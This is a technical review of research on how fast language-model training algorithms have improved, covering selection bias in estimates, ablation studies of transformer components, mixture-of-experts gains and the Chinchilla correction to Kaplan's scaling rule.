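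Scher distinguishes this kind of catching up from progress at the frontier. Once one company has built a capable model, others know that the result is possible and can train smaller models on its output, a technique called distillation. For instance, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. The newer model took more compute to run because it wrote much longer answers while reasoning, so part of the saving in training compute was a shift to compute at the time of use. Scher's overall estimate for catching up is a 20-fold reduction per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

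In 2026 Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess, which includes post-training (the later training that shapes a model for particular tasks), is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He says the guess might change from day to day.

| Source | Measure of ability | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
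|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts | About 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%); 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6 | 1 to 50 across model families |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | About 3.5 | 2 to 40 (95%), as listed by Anson Ho |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | 16 or 57; overall view 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) for the overall view |
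| Anson Ho | Judgement from all of these | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The differences between the central figures grow when compounded. A gain of 3 times a year becomes 243 times over five years, while 20 times a year becomes 3.2 million times. Some of the agreement at the low end is also weak evidence for a single rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 8-month halving with a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 times a year from a study of prices. The post argues that the three figures describe quite different things and that their agreement is misleading. The price study measures the cost of running models, which can fall without any saving in training.

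### When better-funded developers also have better methods

The 2024 equation assumes that everyone who publishes in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is plainly false, and that the differences between developers may be related to how much compute and data they choose to use. If they are, the fit will attribute to compute some gains that came from better methods, or the reverse.

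An invented example shows the effect. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a test score. A small developer trains with 1 unit of compute in the first year and 10 in the second, and a large developer trains with 10 and then 100. Both developers' methods improve by a factor of 10 between the two years. The table shows what a researcher would infer from compute, date and score if one developer's methods were also about 3.2 times better than the other's in both years, an advantage worth 5 points.

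| Who has better methods | First-year scores (small, large) | Second-year scores (small, large) | Inferred value of 10 times the compute | Inferred gain from methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 10 | 20, 30 | 10 points | 10 times |
| Large developer | 0, 15 | 20, 35 | 15 points | 2.2 times |
| Small developer | 0, 5 | 20, 25 | 5 points | 1,000 times |

When the large developer has better methods, it scores 15 points more than the small one in the same year with ten times the compute, and the researcher credits all 15 to compute. Each developer's score rises by 20 points between the years. The tenfold growth in its compute seems to explain 15 of them, leaving only 5 for better methods. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, those 5 points are equivalent to 2.2 times as much compute, when the true gain is equivalent to 10 times as much. If the small developer has the better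 methods, the researcher underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates the gain from methods by a factor of 100. The equation fits all four scores perfectly in every row, so a good fit does not rule out this error.

Whitfill thinks the bias could go in either direction. Companies with the largest datasets may also employ the best engineers, but a company with much better methods can lead the market with a modest amount of data and has less reason to collect more. He simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, with the true rate of progress in data efficiency set at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when methods and data had a moderate positive correlation (0.5), and 93% when the correlation was equally strong but negative. He warns that the exact size of the bias depends on how much he let methods vary.

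One comparison suggests that Ho and colleagues greatly overestimated the rate of progress. Experiments that vary the amount of data with a fixed method give an exponent β of about 0.37, whereas their fit gave 0.04. The yearly rate is calculated by dividing by β, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If the whole estimate needed this correction, compute requirements would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap and suggested that most of their models fall in a range of compute where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes.

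Anson Ho has since acknowledged that the objection could be devastating for the 2024 estimate. He still believes that progress is several-fold a year, because different approaches are all consistent with that rate. The two studies that estimated the return to compute within model families are the most useful, because differences between developers cannot distort a comparison of one developer's small and large models. These studies still found gains of about 6-fold and 3.5-fold a year. Their results make the full ninefold correction hard to believe, at least for recent models, but this conclusion depends heavily on a few model families.

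### What the yearly rate includes

Even a perfectly accurate rate would combine the effects of everything that improved over time and is not in the equation. That includes better data, which Anson Ho now suspects was the larger part. Engineering also contributes indirectly. FlashAttention, whose own compute-equivalent gain is 1, helped make longer texts practical. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the growing length of text that models can use may have lowered loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

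Researchers also cannot tell from the rate whether progress came in small steps or large ones. A decade in which the field improves 1.6-fold every year ends with about the same total gain, 100-fold, as a decade in which a single idea brings the whole gain at the midpoint. If models appear evenly over the ten years, fitting a constant rate gives about 1.6-fold a year for the first decade and about 2-fold for the second. Confidence intervals as wide as those in the published studies would not distinguish the two.

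Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace by letting the rate of progress differ before and after a chosen year. Progress appeared much faster after the start of 2017, the year of the transformer, but the difference was slight for the other years they tried, and they consider the test too weak to rule out smaller changes. They also tried to measure progress without the transformer by dropping every transformer from the data. The central estimate hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but this is only weak evidence that older designs were improving just as quickly, because the confidence interval was wide enough to include no progress.

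The total attributed to algorithms may even include some effects of scale. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecasting model that the compute available for experiments drives algorithmic progress, and that researchers' labour is not the bottleneck. On that assumption, much of the progress attributed to better algorithms in the record was itself a product of larger budgets, and if compute grew half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. They chose the assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics, and their data do not test it. Ho and colleagues recommend experiments for measuring what a particular innovation contributed, since an experimenter can change one component and keep the rest fixed.

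## Experiments that remove or swap single innovations

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had calculated from published models. They tested single changes that developers made between 2012 and 2023, then trained old and new designs at a range of sizes. The current version of their paper, part of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, accounts for a gain of about 3,360-fold. Most commentary quotes the first version, from November 2025, which gave different totals, including 6,930-fold for the same period.

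### Removing one refinement at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component from a working system to measure how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped in one older component at a time. They trained each version on 20 tokens of web text per parameter and tried several learning rates, which control how much the model is adjusted at each step. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in 200, so these were very weak models.

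| Component | What it does | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | After each layer's calculation → before it | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | Turns errors into corrections of the parameters | SGD → AdamW | 1.67 |
| Positional encoding | Tells the model where each token stands | Sinusoidal → rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships | GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.17 |
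| Type of normalization | As above | LayerNorm → RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of corrections during training | Older schedules → cosine | Under 1.05 |

These gains are all below 2, and they tend to be smaller than the gains in the papers that introduced the methods. For rotary encoding, Sanderson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.7 from the original paper, while an independent test cited by Gundlach and colleagues found only 1.1 to 1.3. People who invent a method have reason to tune it well, so a history compiled from their papers will probably overstate each method's contribution.

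The gains also overlap. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built the Retro Transformer, which restores the older activation function, normalization, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule together. If the four separate gains multiplied, the Modern Transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than the Retro one, but the measured difference was 1.33 times. From an LSTM to the Modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Removing a single component from a modern design can also hurt performance more than adding it originally helped. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it.

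How much the gains appear to overlap depends on how they are estimated. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted through runs of many sizes. Comparing individual training curves instead gives 2.7 for the four refinements and 5.9 for the whole path. The evidence for overlap is therefore fairly strong for the path from the LSTM but much weaker for the four refinements alone.

Three kinds of improvement were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. They put the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts at no more than a factor of 2. Better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, might add a factor of about 1.7, since one study found that an inefficient tokenizer raised training cost by 68%. Most common web datasets differ in efficiency by less than a factor of 3, although the developers of one, DCLM, claim a tenfold gain.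 Together the three improvements multiply to a little under 10, which raises the small-scale total from 7.9 to about 76. Gundlach and colleagues had set out to explain a gain of 22,000, which is nearly 300 times larger.

The low total may partly reflect what researchers were trying to do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress favoured large runs, but suggests this may have been because developers were scaling up compute. With compute fixed, they might have found more ways to improve small models, as academic labs do to some extent now. So 76 is an estimate of what researchers achieved for small models, which may be less than they could have achieved.

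### How the transformer's lead grows

The ablations measured each gain at a single model size. Gundlach and colleagues then trained the Modern Transformer, the Retro Transformer and an LSTM at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. A full series of runs took about 12 hours on eight V100 chips, released in 2017, and the largest single runs used only around 10^17 FLOP.

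The two transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM fell steadily further behind. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much near the top of the tested range. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to the compute of a leading model in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, the multiple rose to about 77.

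The gap widens because the curves have different slopes. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted scaling exponents of 0.093 for the Modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The gain grows as C^(1 − a/b), where C is the old method's compute, a is its exponent and b is the new method's exponent. From the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, this power is about 0.25, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.8.

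Another way to measure the gain is to divide the compute an LSTM needs to match a given transformer by the transformer's compute. The LSTM's compute grows as the transformer's compute raised to the power b/a, so the gain grows as the transformer's compute raised to the power b/a − 1. Since b/a − 1 is about 0.33, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.1. The table illustrates this using these exponents and an assumed gain of 6 at 10^15 FLOP.

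| Transformer run (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | LSTM run with the same loss (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 | 6×10^15 |
| 10^17 | 27 | 2.7×10^18 |
| 10^20 | 260 | 2.6×10^22 |
| 10^22 | 1,200 | 1.2×10^25 |

The size of the gain depends on which model's compute is held fixed. In this example, an LSTM would need about 1,200 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, but a transformer would need only about 200 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP, because that LSTM is a much weaker model. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain by the old method's compute, but their 2023 totals follow from the fitted curves only if the transformer's compute is held fixed.

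### The total at 2023 compute

For 2023 they used a budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, taken from the growth trend among notable models, though the largest runs that year used far more. They then multiplied the gains from the changes they studied. The table assigns credit in proportion to the logarithm of each gain, so the transformer's share is 2.55 divided by 3.53.

| Change | Gain at 1.3×10^22 FLOP | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
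|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The Chinchilla correction, a better division of compute between model size and data, is also scale-dependent, so scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining factor of 2.6 is roughly the product of the gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts and the gain of 1.33 from modern refinements. The total excludes better data and tokenizers because Gundlach and colleagues considered the estimates of their gains too uncertain.

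The reconstructed gain of 3,360 falls short of the 22,000 target by a factor of about 6.5. A threefold gain from data and a 1.7-fold gain from tokenizers would together account for a factor of about 5. Part of the gap may also come from an error in the target, since Ho and colleagues' median halving time implies a gain of 7,400, only about twice the reconstructed one. But their confidence interval is so wide that coming close to either figure is weak evidence that the reconstruction is right.

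In this reconstruction, one architecture change brought nearly three quarters of the progress, although most of its value appeared only as developers trained larger models. This fits progress through rare ideas much better than progress through many modest fixes. The result also seems to contradict Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2 for the transformer. But many of the models behind that estimate were small, and at the smallest sizes Gundlach and colleagues compared, the LSTM trailed even the Retro Transformer by a factor of about 6. Both results could be correct if the transformer's lead grows with model size.

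### How much depends on extrapolation

Almost all of the 2023 total is extrapolated beyond the range of the experiments. The largest runs used around 10^17 FLOP, and the curves have to hold for another five orders of magnitude to reach 1.3×10^22 FLOP. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 352 times the compute of a leading 2023 transformer to test whether it performs as well.

Published translation results partly check the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for 2017. Sanderson and colleagues compared the figures in the original transformer paper and found that the smaller version matched or beat the best earlier English-to-French system with 23 times less compute. The larger version performed about as well as a group of convolutional networks that had used 52 times more. Most of these runs used between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, and their gains are not far from the extrapolated figure.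 But the older translation systems were not all LSTMs, and translation is a different task from predicting web text. The results make the early part of the extrapolation more believable but don't test the last few factors of ten.

Small errors in the slopes can change the total greatly when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the exponents by a quarter while keeping the LSTM's measured performance at 10^16 FLOP, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without keeping that point fixed, the new curve no longer matched their actual runs, and the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of the gain in every case. The shares are therefore more reliable than the total, at least if the LSTM's curve really is flatter.

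The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but it does not cover the possibility that someone could train a better LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tested a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse than their one-layer version at every size. They also turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, and the loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Such a large gain from changing one setting makes it more plausible that other improvements remain to be found. For example, a different setting might improve on the 32-token span over which the LSTM learned from errors, which was inherited from an older recipe.

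Other choices may have held back the transformer. Every model in the experiments read passages of just 128 tokens, and earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that transformers outperform LSTMs by making use of long contexts. Gundlach and colleagues also cite some independent support for a difference in slope, a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol that found a steeper exponent for transformers. Other studies they cite compared older pairs of architectures and found almost no difference, so a new architecture does not necessarily produce a steeper curve.

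The experiments did not directly test the effect of data, since every model trained on the same kind of web text. This could be a serious omission, because many theorists think that the data largely determine the exponent, in which case better data selection might act like a scale-dependent innovation. The study also ends in 2023, before models trained to reason at length became common. Its shares describe progress in predicting text over the period it covers, and may not apply to what AI companies have done since.

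### Mixture-of-experts at larger sizes

The fixed gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts is probably too low for large runs. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and compared mixture-of-experts models with dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token. At each compute budget from 10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOP, models did better when a smaller fraction of the experts processed each token, down to 0.8%, the lowest they tested. The advantage over dense models also grew with the compute budget.

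Their fitted formula predicts a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts. At that fraction, the formula implies that the gain rises by roughly a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute, far slower than the doubling that Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply for the transformer over the LSTM.

Tian and colleagues checked the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model reached a lower final loss and slightly better test scores, using less than a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at one large budget, but the claim that the gain grows with compute still depends mostly on the smaller runs.

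Forethought uses this result to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much progress depends on scale. Its note also cites a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024). The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because Tian and colleagues' formula gives a smaller gain at 10^20 than at 10^22. There is also theoretical disagreement, as *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly lowers the loss curve without making it steeper. Counting FLOP also leaves out memory, which has to hold all the experts even though few are used at a time, so *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) treats memory as a limit.

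If the gain at 2023 compute really was 7, the total would rise from 3,360 to about 11,800, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%. The transformer's share would fall from 72% to about 63%, because a second architectural change would account for more of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of scaling experts may be scale-dependent, but point out that these came after the period they studied. The higher figure is therefore more relevant to recent models than to that period.

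### Whether smaller changes can steepen the curve

Gundlach and colleagues treat the modern refinements as scale-invariant because the Modern and Retro Transformers have similar exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. Taken literally, even that difference would roughly double the refinements' value between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP, an effect that small tests can easily miss.

More recent experiments suggest that it is worth looking for innovations whose gains grow with compute. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested several modest changes to the transformer and worked out separate training settings for each design, so that poor tuning would not distort the slopes of the scaling curves. One change, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an early block, gave a gain of 1.25 at 10^20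 FLOP. Another, which starts training with a shallower network and adds layers partway through, gave 1.55. Both gains increased with compute. A run of the growing network with eight times the compute of any run used to fit the curves gave a gain of about 1.8, as its curve predicted. Chen and colleagues project a gain of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

If they are right, some refinements that look minor in a small ablation matter considerably more in a leading model, and the 12% that Gundlach and colleagues assign to everything else is too low. Liu and Gore (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They claim that general features of current language models fix the exponents, whatever the details of the architecture or data, and that near-term improvement will come from the constants that set the height of the curve. Their paper is a position paper, and the runs by Chen and colleagues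 are direct evidence against the strongest form of its argument. But the gains measured in those runs are small, and the run that checked the projection was nearly 10,000 times smaller than a 10^25 FLOP run.

### Tests on slightly larger models

Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about large innovations with a less exact method. They estimated most gains from published results. Their estimates were 20- to 50-fold for the transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts, and about 1.7-fold each for layer normalization and rotary encoding. Some of these comparisons are rough. For example, the 11-fold estimate compares the hours of chip time needed to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which also differ in their chips and many of their training methods.

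They also ran experiments on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and they calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss by the number the modified model needed. Two of the methods they tested change attention. Multi-query attention lets parts of the mechanism that normally work separately share some of their calculations, and sparse attention limits each token to drawing on only some of the earlier ones.

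| Method | Sanderson and colleagues' classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

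The first two methods hurt the smaller model but barely hurt the larger one, as one would expect if their benefits appear with scale. Neither beat the plain model, though, so the experiment shows their harm shrinking as the model grew, but no compute-dependent gain. The supposedly compute-independent methods are a bigger problem for the classification, because their combined gain fell by about half from the smaller model to the larger. If that continued, they would contribute little to a large model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, however, and the runs were shorter than a full training run, which would have lasted about 600,000 steps.

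These results also complicate the finding that gains overlap. In the smaller model, the separate gains from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention multiply to about 3.65, close to the 3.48 achieved by combining them. Sanderson and colleagues added improvements to a plain model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a modern one. Removing improvements is more likely to create mismatched parts, so ablations may exaggerate single gains in a way that additions do not.

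Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, draws on the work, which he co-wrote, to suggest that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, and that developers need a great deal of compute to find and test them. He reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments run at the full scale of the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of the best chips. Gundlach and colleagues' runs partly support Davidson's view, since the transformer's steeper curve was visible at 10^17 FLOP to people who knew to look for it.

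Public experiments can test only public innovations. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find gains, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and very occasionally about 10. If their effects did not overlap, thirty-two gains of 1.2 would multiply to about 340, nearly the same as the transformer's 352-fold gain. A company could plausibly accumulate that many over several years. Steady refinement inside companies could therefore have contributed a lot, especially after 2023, but the academic experiments provide no evidence of how much.

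*Deep Neural Nets* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, tested how much later methods could improve a 1989 network without changing its basic design. Yann LeCun and colleagues had built the network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Karpathy kept its small dataset and overall structure but used a modern optimizer, loss function and activation function, along with dropout and slightly shifted copies of the training images. The error rate on new digits fell by about 60%, from 4.1% to 1.6%. All of these changes kept the convolutional design, though some of the methods were new ideas when they were introduced. The drop in error rate cannot be converted into a compute-equivalent gain for language models. Karpathy expected further improvement to require more data and a larger network, and so more compute.

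## The Chinchilla correction to model size and data

The second-largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction came from a better balance between model size and training data, which added no new component to the model. Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer on a fixed compute budget who doubles N has to halve D. A model that is too small stops improving much however long it trains, and one that is too large uses up the budget after training on too little text. Leading developers got this balance wrong for about two years.

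### Two rules for dividing a budget

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, which leaves the amount of text to grow as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule makes the model about five times larger and trains it on about twice as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reopened the question of how to split compute between model size and training text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for several different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, so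 that loss traced a U-shaped curve for each budget with the best size at the bottom. These two methods found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.50 and 0.49, respectively. Third, they fitted all the final losses to the formula that Ho and colleagues also started from, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. This fit gave an exponent of 0.46. All three results imply that model size and training text should grow roughly in step, so with ten times the compute, each should be about three times larger.

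DeepMind could test this against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four.

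Chinchilla's split between model size and data was not its only change. It also had a better optimizer (AdamW in place of Adam), a slightly different tokenizer and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two optimizer setups on a model of 680 million parameters, Chinchilla's clearly performed better, so some of the improvement had nothing to do with the split. In a smaller test that isolates the split better, they trained two models with 10^21 FLOP each. One had 4.7 billion parameters, the size Kaplan's rule recommends, and the other had 2.8 billion, close to the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. With the same batch size, learning rate and model proportions, the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

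### What the better split was worth

The fitted formula gives a way to put a number on the gain. For Gopher, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2512 = 1.993, and for Chinchilla it is 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937. More than four fifths of Gopher's loss above the floor came from too little text. Chinchilla gave up a little on the size term and gained much more on the text term. (By the 6ND approximation it also used 17% more compute, too little to account for the difference.)

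Matching Gopher with the least compute requires a split between parameters and data at which shifting compute from one to the other no longer helps. This happens when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. Solving for a loss of 1.993 gives a model with 16 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3×10^23 FLOP. Gopher took 5.0×10^23, so a well-balanced run would have needed about a quarter of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 4.

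But that run has 80 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. The constants are wrong, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 data points from a chart in the 2022 paper by reading the position and colour of each dot, then fitted the formula again. The original fit had two faults. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best answer, because the original team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them. Stopping early also produced a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take some 600,000 training runs.

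Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These give a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla and with the first two methods, so the rule survives. The estimate of what it was worth falls by half:

| Constants | Gopher's predicted loss | Chinchilla's predicted loss | Cheapest run matching Gopher | Share of Gopher's compute |
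|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.993 | 1.937 | 16 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 25% |
| Published, without rounding | 1.967 | 1.921 | 23 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 32% |
| Corrected | 2.000 | 1.974 | 47 billion parameters, 0.9 trillion tokens | 50% |

The corrected constants fit the recovered data best, so a gain of about 2 at Gopher's budget is the better estimate. The constants are still quite uncertain, especially B, whose standard error is more than half its value.

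### Why the gain grows with compute

The two rules cross at about 1.2×10^20 FLOP, where both give a model of roughly a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. That is close to the largest size Kaplan and colleagues trained. Above that compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model too large by a further factor of about 1.7 for each tenfold increase in compute, since 10^(0.73 − 0.50) is about 1.7. The table compares the rules and uses the corrected constants to estimate the gain from switching. It assumes that the Chinchilla rule uses 20 tokens per parameter and that a run under Kaplan's rule uses twice the minimum compute needed to reach its loss, as his formulas for efficient batch sizes imply.

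| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2×10^20 | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1 billion, 20 billion | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 4.7 billion, 36 billion | 2.9 billion, 58 billion | 1.1 |
| 1.3×10^22 | 30 billion, 71 billion | 10 billion, 210 billion | 1.5 |
| 5×10^23 | 440 billion, 190 billion | 65 billion, 1.3 trillion | 3.3 |

Small errors in dividing compute between model size and data raise the loss only slightly, because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The inefficiency becomes serious when the model is several times too large, at which point most of the reducible loss comes from having too little training text.

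The constants and exponents in the loss formula are the same for both rules, but the choice of model size (N) and data (D) differs. Kaplan's choice gets further from the best one as the compute budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues therefore describe the change as scale-dependent, though not a simple shift of exponent like the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

Their estimate of 3.7 for the gain at 1.3×10^22 FLOP looks high. With the corrected constants, the calculation gives 1.5, or about 2.4 without the factor of two in Kaplan's compute figures. As they acknowledge, it is also unclear which recipe the developers of many models followed. At Gopher's budget, Kaplan's rule would have recommended 440 billion parameters, but DeepMind built a much smaller model. GPT-3, Gopher and several other large models of the period each trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size, which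 looks more like a shared habit than a formula. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that hardware limits usually led researchers to train smaller models for longer than their rule advised. The gain developers got in 2022 was therefore probably smaller than the calculated gain from switching between the two rules.

### Where Kaplan's result went wrong

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the old result and then removed its errors one at a time, in more than 900 training runs. They began from the raw exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between corrections. On one web dataset, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

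| Change, added to the ones above | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Settings close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each size, and drop the decay | 0.50 |

The first error was in how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and compute. They left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because this gave cleaner trends. They also left out the compute of the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This hardly matters for a large model. But in the smallest models Porian and colleagues trained, the final layer accounted for about 90% of the compute, so leaving it out made small runs appear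 to use far less compute than they did and made the trend too steep.

Warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs to its full value, distorted the small runs in a different way. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. A small model with a small compute budget had to keep training to finish the warmup, so it appeared to need more text than it did. Because this overestimate was at the low end, the need for text seemed to grow very slowly with compute, and nearly all of a larger budget seemed best used on a bigger model. Large batches made the problem worse because small models then received only a few hundred weight updates in total.

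Hoffmann and colleagues had instead attributed Kaplan's result to using one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. Matching the schedule to the run does lower the loss, but Porian and colleagues found that it barely changed the exponent, and their final setup reached 0.50 with no learning-rate decay at all. The 2022 paper's explanation of why the old rule failed was therefore mostly wrong, although its own rule was right.

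In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion without training large models. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and used it to simulate 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. They then left out the embedding parameters, as Kaplan had, and fitted a power law to the results. The exponent came out close to 0.73, so measuring small models this way would give something like Kaplan's number even if Chinchilla's law holds. Pearce and Song attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted than Porian and colleagues do, but both groups conclude that the error arose at the small end of the range.

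### Training past the ratio

Developers today often depart from the Chinchilla ratio on purpose. The ratio minimizes the cost of training, but a company that serves a model to millions of people also pays for every token the model processes or generates. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes the alternative of training a smaller model on more text than the ratio implies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats 20 tokens per parameter as an empirical calibration. It places GPT-3 and Gopher at 1 to 2 tokens per parameter and deliberately overtrained models far above 20.

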